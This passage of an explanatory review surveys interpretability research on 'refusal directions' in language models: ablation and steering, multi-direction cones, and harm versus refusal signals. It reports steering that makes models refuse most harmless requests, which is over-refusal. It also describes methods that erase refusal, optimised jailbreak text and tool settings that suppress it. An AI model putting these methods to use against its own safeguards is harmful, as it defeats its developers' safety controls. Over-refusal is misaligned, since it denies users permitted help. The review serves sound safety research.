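Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, when it chose between two names to complete a sentence. They used an optimisation method to find a direction inside one MLP layer that affected the choice. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 per cent, yet patching the whole layer slightly strengthened that preference. When they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the layer's output, the effect shrank to 13.5 per cent. Patching along a direction found in the residual stream had an effect of 140.7 per cent, enough to reverse the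 preference, and a similar removal lowered this only to 127.5 per cent. Makelov and colleagues conclude that patching in the residual stream, where the refusal experiments take place, is less prone to the illusion.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and the test behind it. They apply the test to unit 3 in the tiny network. The output depends on a mixture of units 2 and 3, so the test counts part of the direction for unit 3 as ignored. Patching only the remaining part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so unit 3 fails the test even though it is the one unit that carries the signal. They also note that the suspicious direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything.

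Makelov and colleagues had already given a partial reply. They argue that several components in GPT-2 contribute to the preference, so one that consistently shifts it by half is important even if it rarely changes the model's answer alone. They also concede that the labels in the tiny network are artificial, since rotating the coordinates would turn the "illusory" direction into the faithful one. But they think the distinction still matters in a real model, where such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

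Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction by taking a difference in means, which gives it some protection from this problem. In the tiny network, the average activations for large and small inputs differ in units 1 and 3 but not in unit 2, which is always zero. A difference-in-means direction therefore has no component along unit 2, and erasing it cannot switch that unit on. In general, a pathway that is equally inactive on harmful and harmless prompts cancels out in the subtraction. Optimisation methods lack this protection because they can select any direction that changes the output.

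However, this protection holds only at the layer and token where the team computed the averages, and they erased the same vector everywhere else too. Better evidence comes from a model that nobody has altered internally. Arditi and colleagues took a set of harmful requests and appended a string of text that makes Qwen 1.8B comply with such requests. Activity along the refusal direction fell towards the level of harmless prompts. In that model, at least, activity along the direction follows changes in refusal that come from the prompt alone, which would not happen if the pathway were always inactive.

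### What counts as zero

Directional ablation sets the component along the refusal direction to zero, but zero may not correspond to the absence of refusal. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) argues that typical activations often lie far from zero, so ablation can put a model in a state it would never normally reach. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and here the constant sets the level that counts as no refusal.

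In the earlier two-dimensional example, activations averaged (1, 1) on harmless prompts and (4, 5) on harmful ones, and the direction was (0.6, 0.8). The harmless average has a component of 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 along it, and the harmful average has 2.4 + 4 = 6.4. An ordinary harmless request therefore sits at 1.4, and plain ablation goes past that level to 0. Marshall and colleagues propose a corrected version:

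$$x' = x - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top}x + \hat r\,\hat r^{\top}\mu + \alpha r$$

Here μ is the harmless average, r is the full difference between the two averages, and α sets the amount of refusal. Plain ablation turns the harmful average, (4, 5), into (0.16, −0.12), which resembles neither group. The corrected version turns it into the harmless average, (1, 1), when α = 0 and leaves it at (4, 5) when α = 1.

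The team tested the correction on ten models. It mattered most in an RWKV model, which is a recurrent network, unlike the transformers that Arditi and colleagues studied. Plain ablation made this model produce meaningless characters, while the corrected version gave fluent answers to a harmful request. Compared with plain addition, the correction also made refusal in Llama 3 8B depend more on α and less on how much refusal the prompt had already caused.

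A failed ablation is therefore weak evidence that a model has no refusal direction, because the experimenter may have used the wrong zero point. A successful ablation is also harder to interpret. If zero lies well below the average for harmless requests, ablation removes the response to a harmful request but may also make the model more compliant than usual. Its behavior after ablation would then be poor evidence of how it would have behaved without safety training.

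Marshall and colleagues still use a single direction, so their correction refines the main result. The control it gives is imperfect. Values of α slightly below 0 and slightly above 1 worked best, which they take as a sign that the vectors may be flawed or that ablation may not erase everything. In preliminary experiments, more sophisticated erasure methods did not improve the results and often made them worse.

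### Side effects

If the refusal direction affected only refusal, changing it would leave the model's other behaviour alone. Arditi and colleagues' benchmark results suggest that erasing it comes close to this, apart from the drop on TruthfulQA. Strengthening refusal can do far more harm. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues amplified a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. At the stronger of their two main settings, refusals of unsafe prompts on one benchmark rose from 58 to 96 per cent, but refusals of safe prompts rose from 6 to 68 per cent. Accuracy fell from 69 to 36 per cent on the general knowledge benchmark MMLU, and from 83 to 36 per cent on school mathematics. The model refused none of the MMLU or mathematics questions, so refusals cannot explain the lower scores.

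A plausible explanation for the contrast with erasure is that a harmless question produces little refusal activity to erase, so the model runs almost as usual. Holding a refusal feature at a high value changes the model's activations on every question, including those unrelated to safety. O'Brien and colleagues also used one sparse autoencoder feature, found from the reply to a single prompt, which may carry more unrelated information than a difference-in-means direction.

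General benchmarks can also miss damage to behaviour closely related to refusal. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered models to stop them refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as one about making a prop knife for a play. They then tested general abilities, refusal of harmful requests, and refusal of the same requests with a jailbreak (text written to get round a model's safeguards) in front. The table gives their results for difference-in-means steering, with training examples included to preserve refusals of harmful requests. Each cell shows the score before and after steering.

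| Model | Harmless but dangerous-sounding requests answered | Safety on harmful requests | Safety with a jailbreak added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.84 → 0.94 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Llama 3B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

The steered models look nearly as safe as before on ordinary harmful requests, and Gemma looks slightly safer. With a jailbreak added, all four are clearly less safe, and Llama 8B's score falls by half. Testing only ordinary requests would have missed this weakening. Arditi and colleagues' benchmarks test abilities that have little to do with refusal, so they could miss similar changes too.

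Steering a model for an unrelated trait can also affect refusal. *Steering Externalities* reports that steering vectors made from benign data can raise the risk of jailbreaks. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness in six models. Depending on the trait, the success rate of simple jailbreaks rose by as much as 57 percentage points or fell by as much as 50. Without a jailbreak, the changes were usually below 15 points.

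A trait's meaning was a poor guide to its effect on safety. Vectors that pointed partly against the refusal direction made the models less safe, and vectors that pointed partly along it made them safer. For one type of jailbreak, the correlation between a vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction and its effect on the jailbreak's success rate was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models. The smallest model, Qwen 2.5 3B, showed no clear relationship.

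This is some of the best support for the single-direction account, because the refusal direction predicted what the trait vectors would do even though Li and colleagues had not chosen them for their effect on refusal. When the team removed the part of each trait vector that lay along the refusal direction, the vector's effect on safety shrank but did not always disappear. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) notes that this removal does not fully restore a model's safety. Its method therefore learns a separate direction for the harmful part of a steering vector, by searching for one whose removal keeps the model safe while the steering still works. If steering affected safety only through the refusal direction, removing that direction from the steering vector should have fully restored safety.

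## One direction or several

Removing the refusal direction from a trait vector did not always remove the vector's effect on safety, which suggests other directions matter too. Several teams have looked for such directions since 2025, and their counts range from one to more than five. These counts conflict less than they seem to because the teams counted different things. Some counted all directions related to refusal, some counted the directions needed to control it, and others counted directions that have no effect on one another.

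A toy model shows how much these counts can differ. Suppose an activation has two entries, and the model refuses if their sum is at least 4. A harmful request produces (3, 3), which sums to 6, so the model refuses. Erasing the first entry leaves (0, 3), which sums to 3, so the model complies. The model also complies if we erase the second entry, the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71), which leaves (0, 0), or any direction in between. Adding enough of any of these directions to a harmless request at (1, 1) raises the sum to at least 4 and causes a refusal.

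This model therefore has infinitely many refusal directions, even though it makes a single decision by a single rule. One of them is enough to control the model. The two separate entries are independent directions, since erasing either one leaves the other at 3.

### Cones of refusal directions

Most of the evidence for several directions comes from Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They used an optimisation method to find a vector, instead of subtracting one average from another. The method started with a random vector and adjusted it until adding more of it made refusal steadily more likely, and erasing it made the model answer harmful requests but barely changed its replies to harmless ones.

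The optimised vectors had milder side effects than difference-in-means vectors. Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 on TruthfulQA without intervention, 52.8 after the team erased the difference-in-means direction and 56.7 after they erased the optimised one. Across seven models, the drop in score was on average 40 per cent smaller with the optimised vectors. Part of the drop that Arditi and colleagues found on this benchmark therefore comes from their choice of direction rather than from the loss of refusals itself.

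The team then searched for whole regions in which every direction has both properties. They call such a region a concept cone. It consists of all the combinations

$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

except zero, where the b's are perpendicular directions and N is the dimension of the cone. In the toy model, the cone is the quarter of the plane between the two axes. The weights cannot be negative because the directions might then work against each other. The direction (0.71, −0.71), for example, raises one entry of the toy activation as much as it lowers the other, so adding it leaves the total unchanged.

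Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They checked each cone by drawing 256 directions from it at random and erasing them one at a time. As the number of dimensions grew, the weakest of these directions became much less effective. This drop was smaller in larger models, perhaps because their longer activation vectors (5,120 entries in Qwen 2.5 14B, against 1,536 in the 1.5B model) have more room for perpendicular directions.

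The cones show that more than one direction can control refusal. They are weaker evidence that a model has several refusal mechanisms, because the toy model also has a cone but only one rule. Its cone also has weak directions at the edges, since erasing one entry reduces the total from 6 to 3, whereas erasing the diagonal reduces it to 0. If the 6 were spread evenly over five entries, erasing one would leave 4.8, and the model would still refuse.

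Another of the team's experiments also suggests that the directions have different effects. For each harmful prompt, the team tried several directions from a four-dimensional cone in Gemma 2 2B and kept the most effective one. For comparison, they randomly sampled the same number of replies using a single direction. With only a few tries, the varied directions stopped more refusals, so different directions seem to work best on different prompts. In the toy model, this would happen if some requests produced (5, 0) and others (0, 5), because erasing the first entry would then affect only the requests that produced (5, 0).

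### Why right angles do not make directions independent

The basic directions of a cone are perpendicular, and it is tempting to assume that perpendicular directions cannot affect each other. At a single layer this is true. If r and v are perpendicular unit directions, erasing v from an activation x leaves the component along r unchanged:

$$r^{\top}\big(x - v\,v^{\top}x\big) = r^{\top}x - (r^{\top}v)(v^{\top}x) = r^{\top}x$$

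But the next layer computes its output from the altered activation. Suppose it adds the first entry to the second whenever the first is positive, so that it would normally turn (2, 1) into (2, 3). If an experimenter has already erased the first entry, the layer receives (0, 1) and leaves it unchanged. The second entry ends up at 1 instead of 3, although the experimenter changed only the first.

Wollschläger and colleagues found this effect in real models. They took a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, erased each in turn, and measured the other's cosine similarity with the activations on 128 harmful instructions. Erasing either one reduced the presence of the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ satisfy it if, at every layer,

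$$\cos(x,\lambda) = \cos(x_{\text{without }\mu},\lambda) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(x,\mu) = \cos(x_{\text{without }\lambda},\mu)$$

where "without" means that the experimenter has erased the other direction at that layer and all earlier ones. In practice, the search makes the two sides nearly equal.

Several refusal directions met this condition with respect to both the difference-in-means direction and one another. Erasing any one of them prevented clearly more refusals than erasing a random vector, although directions found later in the search had smaller effects. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing more of them together prevented more refusals, and erasing four prevented more than erasing the difference-in-means direction alone. Combining difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar gain.

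The team concludes that several independent mechanisms drive refusal, but "mechanism" may be too strong a word. The two entries of the toy model are independent, and erasing both lowers the total further than erasing one, but both contribute to a single decision. If a model had several mechanisms that could each produce a refusal alone, erasing one would usually have little effect, unless most requests triggered only one. The experiments give stronger support to the claim that refusal has several separate inputs.

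Intervening on an optimised direction may work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, a concern also raised in the dispute between Makelov's and Wu's teams. To address this, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for text that would lower activity along the first independent direction when appended to a harmful request. With the text they found, the model complied 36 per cent of the time, about as often as when they erased the direction. This shows that a prompt can change activity along the direction, though text that a program has optimised for this purpose isn't typical input. They also acknowledge that every search for directions aimed at the same target replies. They had produced the refusals and harmful answers among those replies by adding or erasing the difference-in-means direction, so the searches may have missed mechanisms that work differently.

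### What training against jailbreaks changes

Another way to count directions is to measure how training changes a model's activations. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse jailbreaks, one with supervised fine-tuning and the other with DPO. At each layer, they fitted a linear map from the activations before training to those after it, then split the change into perpendicular directions ranked by size. The effective rank is the number of directions needed to account for a chosen share of the change.

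The effective rank depends on the chosen threshold. If three directions account for 9, 1 and 1 units of the change, the first covers 82 per cent and the first two cover 91 per cent, so the effective rank is 1 at a threshold of 80 per cent and 2 at 90 per cent. In the supervised version, Pan and colleagues found an effective rank of 1 throughout the first ten layers at every threshold they tried. It peaked around layer 20 and returned to 1 at the last layer. With DPO, it kept rising to the last layer, which they tentatively attribute to the more varied replies that preference data encourages.

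In the later layers, the largest direction predicted whether the model would refuse, and erasing it at layer 25 removed the trained model's ability to refuse. Words about the harmful subject of a request activated it most strongly. At layer 14, one smaller direction responded to words that set up a fictional or hypothetical scene, and another to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. The team found that the fiction direction slightly weakened the largest direction at layer 25 and the role-play direction slightly strengthened it, while the largest direction at layer 14 contributed about five times as much as either. Erasing one of the smaller directions made the model comply with one family of jailbreaks, though it still refused the others.

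So in this model, several features influence one dominant refusal signal. But Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was already a safety-tuned chat model, so the experiment shows what extra training against jailbreaks adds but gives little evidence about how refusal first develops. Fiction and role-play probably appear among the directions because the training data was full of them.

The new directions also barely resemble the usual refusal direction. Even the most predictive of the first 100 at each layer had almost no cosine similarity with it. Pan and colleagues suggest that the usual direction is a blend of many features. This is mathematically possible, since a vector made from equal parts of 100 perpendicular directions has a cosine of only 0.1 with each. Another possible explanation is that the extra training taught the model to recognise jailbreaks largely without changing the refusal direction it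 already had.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models decline requests for many reasons besides safety. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, a team at the Qatar Computing Research Institute computed a separate difference-in-means direction for each of 11 categories of request. Some categories concerned safety or policy, such as help with crimes, hate speech and unqualified professional advice. Others covered requests that were incomplete, had no definite answer, needed abilities the model lacks, or treated the model as a person.

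In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. Crime and hate speech had almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.92, while some pairs were close to perpendicular. The directions fell into two groups, one for safety and policy and one for other reasons for refusal. Sampling noise does not explain these differences, because directions computed from different samples of the same category had average cosines above 0.95.

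The method can produce a cosine of 0.5 between two refusal directions even if they have no common refusal component. Ten of the 11 directions were measured from the same pool of harmless prompts. If the averages for harmless prompts, crimes and incomplete requests were equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle. The directions from the harmless average to the other two would then meet at 60 degrees, and the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. The eleventh direction came from a dataset with its own harmless prompts, and its cosines with the four non-safety directions ranged only from −0.06 to 0.24.

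Interventions are therefore a better test of what the directions share. When the team added enough of any one direction, Gemma refused nearly everything. Most of the directions had the same effect in Llama and Qwen, but adding the one for incomplete requests made Llama refuse only about two thirds of requests and Qwen about half. Differences between directions are hard to see when refusal is nearly total, so the results for Gemma at moderate strengths are more informative. Each cell below gives the percentage of harmful requests refused, then the percentage of harmless requests refused.

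| Direction added | Strength 30 | Strength 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Professional advice | 98 / 82 | 100 / 100 |
| Help with crimes | 98 / 66 | 100 / 100 |
| General safety | 97 / 59 | 100 / 99 |
| Treating the model as a person | 95 / 38 | 100 / 66 |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 91 / 38 | 95 / 69 |
| Incomplete request | 92 / 38 | 94 / 47 |

The directions have very different effects at equal strength, but much of the difference disappears when their strengths are adjusted separately. The crime direction at strength 30 and the direction for treating the model as a person at strength 60 both made Gemma refuse 66 per cent of harmless requests, and they made it refuse 98 and 100 per cent of harmful ones, respectively. All the directions thus offer a similar trade-off, and none increases refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones.

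The choice of direction had a clearer effect on the stated reason for refusing. On all 25 harmful prompts, Gemma's responses cited its own limitations under the direction for treating the model as a person, and safety under the general safety direction. The effect was weaker in Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, where safety was still the most common reason under the first direction, at 48 and 64 per cent.

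Results were less uniform when directions were erased. The team erased one safety-derived direction and tested Gemma on requests it had always refused before. Gemma then refused at most 15 per cent of the requests in each safety and policy category, but 34 to 45 per cent in the other four categories, which had nothing to do with safety. Some non-safety refusals therefore survived, though the erasure stopped more than half of them. Llama and Qwen refused 11 to 49 per cent of the requests in those four categories. Because the team had selected the requests by Gemma's refusals, it is unclear how many the other two models would have refused without the erasure.

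Some of the remainder may not be refusal in the usual sense, because the classifier that scored the replies sometimes counted a request for clarification as a refusal. If someone asks for a summary of an article and forgets to attach it, a model with no refusal mechanism would still have to ask for the article.

The 11 directions also worked much less well for erasing than for adding. None of them, when erased, stopped more than 14 per cent of Gemma's refusals across the full range of requests. Geometry accounts for some of this. Suppose a model has one control direction, and another direction has a cosine of ρ with it. Adding the second direction pushes the control up by ρ for each unit, so at a cosine of 0.5 an experimenter only has to add twice as much. But if the refusal signal lies along the control direction, erasing the second direction leaves a fraction

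$$1-\rho^2$$

of the signal. At a cosine of 0.5, three quarters remains, and no increase in strength can help, because an experimenter cannot erase a direction more than completely. A vector can therefore be good at causing refusals and poor at stopping them.

The team also reports that one direction mixed from all 11 categories stopped 70 to 87 per cent of refusals, and takes this as a sign of a shared core. But in the detailed results, Qwen's 87 per cent comes from a direction built from a single dataset, and the figures for Llama and Gemma are the best of several runs with specially filtered prompts. Plain mixtures of the categories stopped an average of 35 per cent of refusals in Qwen, 38 in Llama and 46 in Gemma.

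### Refusing from ignorance

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does not have the problem of shared harmless prompts. It compares refusals for safety with refusals from ignorance, where a model declines because it doesn't know the answer. The dataset has 213 sets of four similar questions: one about something fictional or unknowable, one asking for something sensitive, and a separate harmless counterpart for each, with nearly the same wording. For instance, a request for a person's phone number could be about an invented person or a real private one.

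The team tested three chat models and versions of them it had trained further to refuse both unanswerable and sensitive questions. At the layer where they agreed most, the step from a harmless question to its unanswerable version and the step from a harmless question to its sensitive version had a cosine of 0.70 to 0.79. That is higher than most cosines between safety and non-safety directions in the Qatar team's work, and the two steps have different starting points. The similarity may still partly reflect something other than refusal, because both steps replace an innocuous subject with a more specific or unusual one.

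Son and colleagues trained linear probes on each kind of refusal and tested them on the other. The probe trained on safety refusals was 80 to 86 per cent accurate on refusals from ignorance, about the same as on safety refusals. The probe trained on refusals from ignorance was only 58 to 63 per cent accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50. The team infers that safety refusals rely mostly on the common component, while refusals from ignorance also depend on something specific to them. But the ignorance probe could have learned to spot unfamiliar names, which would help it recognise fictional subjects but not sensitive ones.

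The two kinds of refusal differed markedly only in the last layers. There, the common direction favoured words such as "sorry" over words such as "sure". The difference between the two specific directions separated words about availability from words about law and privacy. The team describes this as committing to a refusal before specifying the grounds.

Adding either direction generally made the models refuse more harmless questions, strongly in the retrained Llama and only a little in the retrained Gemma. This supports the idea that a shared mechanism controls both safety refusals and refusals due to ignorance, but the team did not test whether erasing the safety direction stops the second kind. The evidence that models decide to refuse before they settle on a reason therefore comes mainly from where the signals appear, and a signal can be present in an early layer before the model uses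 it.

### How many dimensions control takes

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) asked how many directions are needed to control refusal. They define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of directions that reliably controls it. Up to that number, each extra direction should improve control or at least not reduce it. Beyond it, further directions should add little. To count as control, adding the directions must cause the behaviour and erasing them must stop it. Incoherent replies count as failures.

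They tested sets of one, two, three and five directions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. For refusals that come from safety training, one direction was enough in both models, and more directions added little. Different mathematical methods also produced different directions that worked about equally well. This is consistent with the cones, since the toy model also has many effective directions and needs only one.

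The safety directions barely reduced refusal on instruction, however, where the prompt tells the model to turn down every request, including harmless ones. Wang and colleagues therefore derived new directions by comparing refusing and helpful replies to the same harmless questions, but even five of these did not give reliable control. Erasing them had little effect in Llama, while in Qwen it changed the refusals but also made the text incoherent.

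One reading of this result is that there are more than five directions, but the two experiments differ in other ways besides the kind of refusal. The safety directions came from harmful and harmless prompts, before the model had replied. The directions for refusal on instruction came from the end of finished replies, where the activations may reflect the text already written more than any decision to refuse. The team also erased directions only in the middle third of the layers. A different method might find a direction that works.

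There may also be no special refusal mechanism. The model may simply follow its instructions, as Llama-2 may have done with its cautious system prompt. This explanation is complicated by the finding that erasing a single safety direction still stopped refusals when the model was instructed to refuse only harmful requests. Perhaps the model needs that direction to tell which requests are harmful, or perhaps this weaker instruction was not enough by itself.

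### Removing political refusals and keeping safety refusals

If a single mechanism controlled all refusals, it should be hard to remove one kind and keep another. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) tried to remove only political refusals from Chinese models that avoid politically sensitive questions. They counted evasive and government-aligned answers as refusals, along with explicit ones. In Qwen3-Next-80B, a steering vector reduced political refusals from 92 to 24 per cent, while the model still refused 99 per cent of the harmful requests in JailbreakBench. The main side effect was a drop from 77 to 68 per cent on a set of engineering questions.

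A single control could produce this result if the two kinds of request activated it to different degrees. Suppose a model refuses any request that scores 2 or higher, political questions score 2.5, and harmful requests score 6. Subtracting 1 from every score gives 1.5 and 5, so the model answers the political questions and still refuses the harmful requests.

The team's other vectors count against this explanation. On the same 80B model, a plain difference-in-means vector left political refusals higher than the selective vector did, at 33 per cent, but reduced safety refusals to 81 per cent. If a single score determined refusal, a vector that removes fewer political refusals should not remove more safety refusals. The two vectors must therefore differ in what they affect as well as in strength. The selective result was an exception, though, since the other seven vectors the team tested on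 this model all lowered safety refusals, to between 81 and 92 per cent.

The method that had worked best on the large model reduced safety refusals to 78 and 55 per cent in two models with 4 billion parameters. García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest that small models represent all refusals in a similar way, while large models represent different kinds of refusal separately. This is plausible, but the large model also has a different architecture, and most vectors were not selective in that model either.

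They also argue that refusal is not one-dimensional because their vector has sizeable values in many of its entries, but a single direction can have sizeable values in thousands of entries.

### One control, many representations

Most of these results best fit the idea that models represent many grounds for refusing along different directions, which feed a common control. This explains why different directions can cause refusals, and why the choice of direction can change the explanation the model gives. It also predicts that the control should work regardless of what triggered it. In *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, 2025), a direction extracted from English prompts stopped refusals in other languages almost perfectly, which supports this prediction. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, likewise describe the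 directions for refusing harmful requests as the same across tasks.

Erasing the shared refusal direction does not stop every refusal, so some refusals do not depend on it. Models still refuse when instructed to, and they still refuse many incomplete or impossible requests. A narrower claim fits this evidence better. In most of the models that researchers have tested, one direction controls the refusals that safety training teaches. Other refusals use that direction to some extent, and a model can also decline because it is following an instruction or has nothing to answer.

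Even the narrower claim only partly explains the political result. A selective vector might act on the inputs to the control, weakening the signal from political topics before it joins the signal from harmful ones. If so, activity along the common direction in later layers should fall for political questions and stay high for harmful requests. Measuring that activity would test this explanation, but García-Ferrero and colleagues measured only the model's replies.

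It is also unclear why directions built from similar prompts can differ so much. Of the Qatar team's 11 directions for Gemma, the general safety direction was the closest to the one that Arditi and colleagues' method finds, but erasing it stopped only 2 per cent of refusals. Erasing another direction, built from a selection of prompts in the same dataset, stopped 76 per cent. If both are estimates of one underlying control, at least one is a poor estimate.

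*Exploring the multi-dimensional refusal subspace* reports that erasing one direction no longer removes refusals in several recent models, though erasing more than one does. Reblitz-Richardson found no single direction that worked cleanly in GPT-OSS-20B. These models may have several controls, or one control whose inputs are so spread out that the usual methods erase only part of the signal. In the toy model with five entries of 1.2, erasing any one entry fails, but erasing the diagonal through all five brings the total to zero. A failure with one direction is therefore not enough to show that a model has more than one control. Ablation can also fail because the experimenter chose the wrong zero point.

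## What the refusal direction represents

Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction by contrasting harmful prompts with harmless ones, but the models also responded differently to the two sets. The direction could therefore represent harm, the act of refusing, or a mixture. Ablation alone can't show which of these is right, because it could stop refusals in any of these cases.

In a simplified example, one entry of an activation measures harm and another measures refusal. Refused harmful requests average (5, 5) and answered harmless requests average (1, 1), so the difference, (4, 4), points halfway between the two concepts. To separate them, an experimenter needs harmful requests that the model answers or harmless requests that it refuses. If the answered harmful requests average (5, 1), subtracting that from the average for refused harmful requests gives (0, 4), which is refusal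 alone.

Even without special prompting, models sometimes answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of mistake to look for separate signals of harmfulness and refusal. Their main experiments covered Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.

### Where in the prompt each signal appears

The team had noticed that chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the marker tokens after the user's message are missing, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens. So they compared activations at the last token of the user's message with activations at the last marker before the reply. At each position, they averaged the activations for refused harmful requests and, separately, for answered harmless ones. They then checked which average was closer to the activations for the model's mistakes.

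At the end of the message, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. Harmful requests that the model later answered lay closer to the harmful requests it refused, and harmless requests that it later refused lay closer to the harmless ones it answered. At the last marker, the activations grouped by whether the model was about to answer or refuse, so a harmful request it was about to answer lay among the harmless requests it was about to answer.

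*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also considers a rival explanation for the grouping at the last marker. The activations there might still represent harm, and the model might answer some harmful requests because it has misclassified them as harmless. The grouping can't rule this out, so the paper uses steering to test it.

### Steering a model while asking it about harm

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the message and a refusal direction at the last marker. Adding either one made the models refuse harmless requests, so a count of refusals could not tell them apart. The team needed a task in which representing harm and refusing would lead to different words. They put each request inside a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. "Certainly" is a typical opening for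 a helpful reply, but here it is the correct answer for a harmful request. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with one harmless and one harmful request:

| Request | Answer without steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (direction added) | No (direction added) |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No (direction added) |

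The harmful request is the better test, because if the refusal direction represented harm, adding more of it should have left the answer at "Certainly". Instead, the model answered that a plainly harmful request could not cause harm. Steering along the refusal direction seems to push the model towards negative words, whether or not the resulting answer is true.

That is good evidence that the direction does not represent harm, but it also raises doubt about whether the direction represents refusal. "No" answers the question, whereas a model that was declining would say that it could not help with it. The direction might therefore represent a decision to decline, or only a tendency to produce words such as "no" and "sorry", which safety training has taught the model to use when it declines. Arditi and colleagues excluded the last fifth of the layers to avoid directions tied to a single word,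 but a direction for a group of negative words could appear in earlier layers.

The harm half of the test has given mixed results in other models. Reblitz-Richardson added a harm direction to Qwen 2.5 14B and reversed 33 per cent of its answers. Doing the same in Llama 3.1 8B reversed 23 per cent. In a second Llama run, which included random directions of the same length for comparison, the harm direction reversed none of the answers and shifted them slightly towards "safe".

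Other experiments place harm recognition upstream of refusal. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that features common to all kinds of harm affected refusal more than features specific to particular kinds, and that suppressing the common features largely blocked the influence of the specific ones. In *Knowing without Acting* (2026), even very large increases along a harm-recognition direction produced no refusal without the attention heads that carry the refusal direction. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that strengthening the harm signal causes refusals, because their models still had a working refusal signal for it to activate. Their harm directions also varied more across categories of harm than their refusal directions did, as expected if many grounds for refusing feed a common control.

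### Harm without refusal

If a model represents harm first and refusal second, something could block the step between them. Zhao and colleagues found this in some jailbreaks, which lowered the refusal signal while the harm signal often stayed high. Latent Guard, their detector based on the harm signal, correctly classified 75 per cent of persuasion-based jailbreaks in Qwen2, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained for the purpose. Further training that made models accept harmful requests also barely changed the harm signal. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that couples the harm and refusal directions, making it harder for a jailbreak to lower one alone.

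Giving a model tools has a similar effect without any jailbreak. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same harmful requests in ordinary conversation and in a setting where they could use software tools. Llama 3.1 8B refused 94 per cent of the requests in conversation but fewer than 10 per cent when instructed to use the tools. The smallest drop, in Gemma 4 12B, was from 94 to 78 per cent. Yet a harm direction computed from conversations still separated harmful from harmless requests in the tool setting. A randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 76 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The models also refused less often with tools than in conversation when the harm scores were equal, so a weaker harm signal cannot account for the whole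 drop.

With ordinary rewording, however, the harm and refusal signals fall together. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, wrote 647 harmful requests in blunt, direct and indirect versions with the same intent. Gemma 4 31B answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. A request counted as answered if at least one of eight replies complied. For 284 requests, the model refused the direct version but answered the indirect one. Between those two versions, the harm signal fell by 2.4 standard deviations of its values on harmless prompts, and the refusal signal also fell.

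Karne's data also allow a rough estimate of how often a model answers despite a clear harm signal. Only 1 per cent of harmless prompts had a harm signal more than 2.1 standard deviations above the harmless average. The signal exceeded that level in 66 per cent of the indirect requests that Gemma refused and 24 per cent of those it answered. Gemma may have answered the other 76 per cent partly because it did not detect the harm.

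However, a harm direction may partly measure how bluntly a request is worded. Like a refusal direction, it comes from a contrast between groups of prompts, and the harmful prompts in standard collections tend to state their aims bluntly. Karne tested this in Qwen3Guard, a model trained to flag unsafe text, by computing the average shift in its activations from indirect to blunt versions of harmless requests. Adding that shift to indirect harmful requests raised the guard's harm signal by 3.8 standard deviations and increased the share it flagged from 26 to 96 per cent.

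### Why the measured overlap varies so much

Zhao and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between their harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2. By contrast, where Rodríguez and colleagues could estimate both directions, the cosine similarities were 76 to 97 per cent of the maximum possible given the noise in their estimates.

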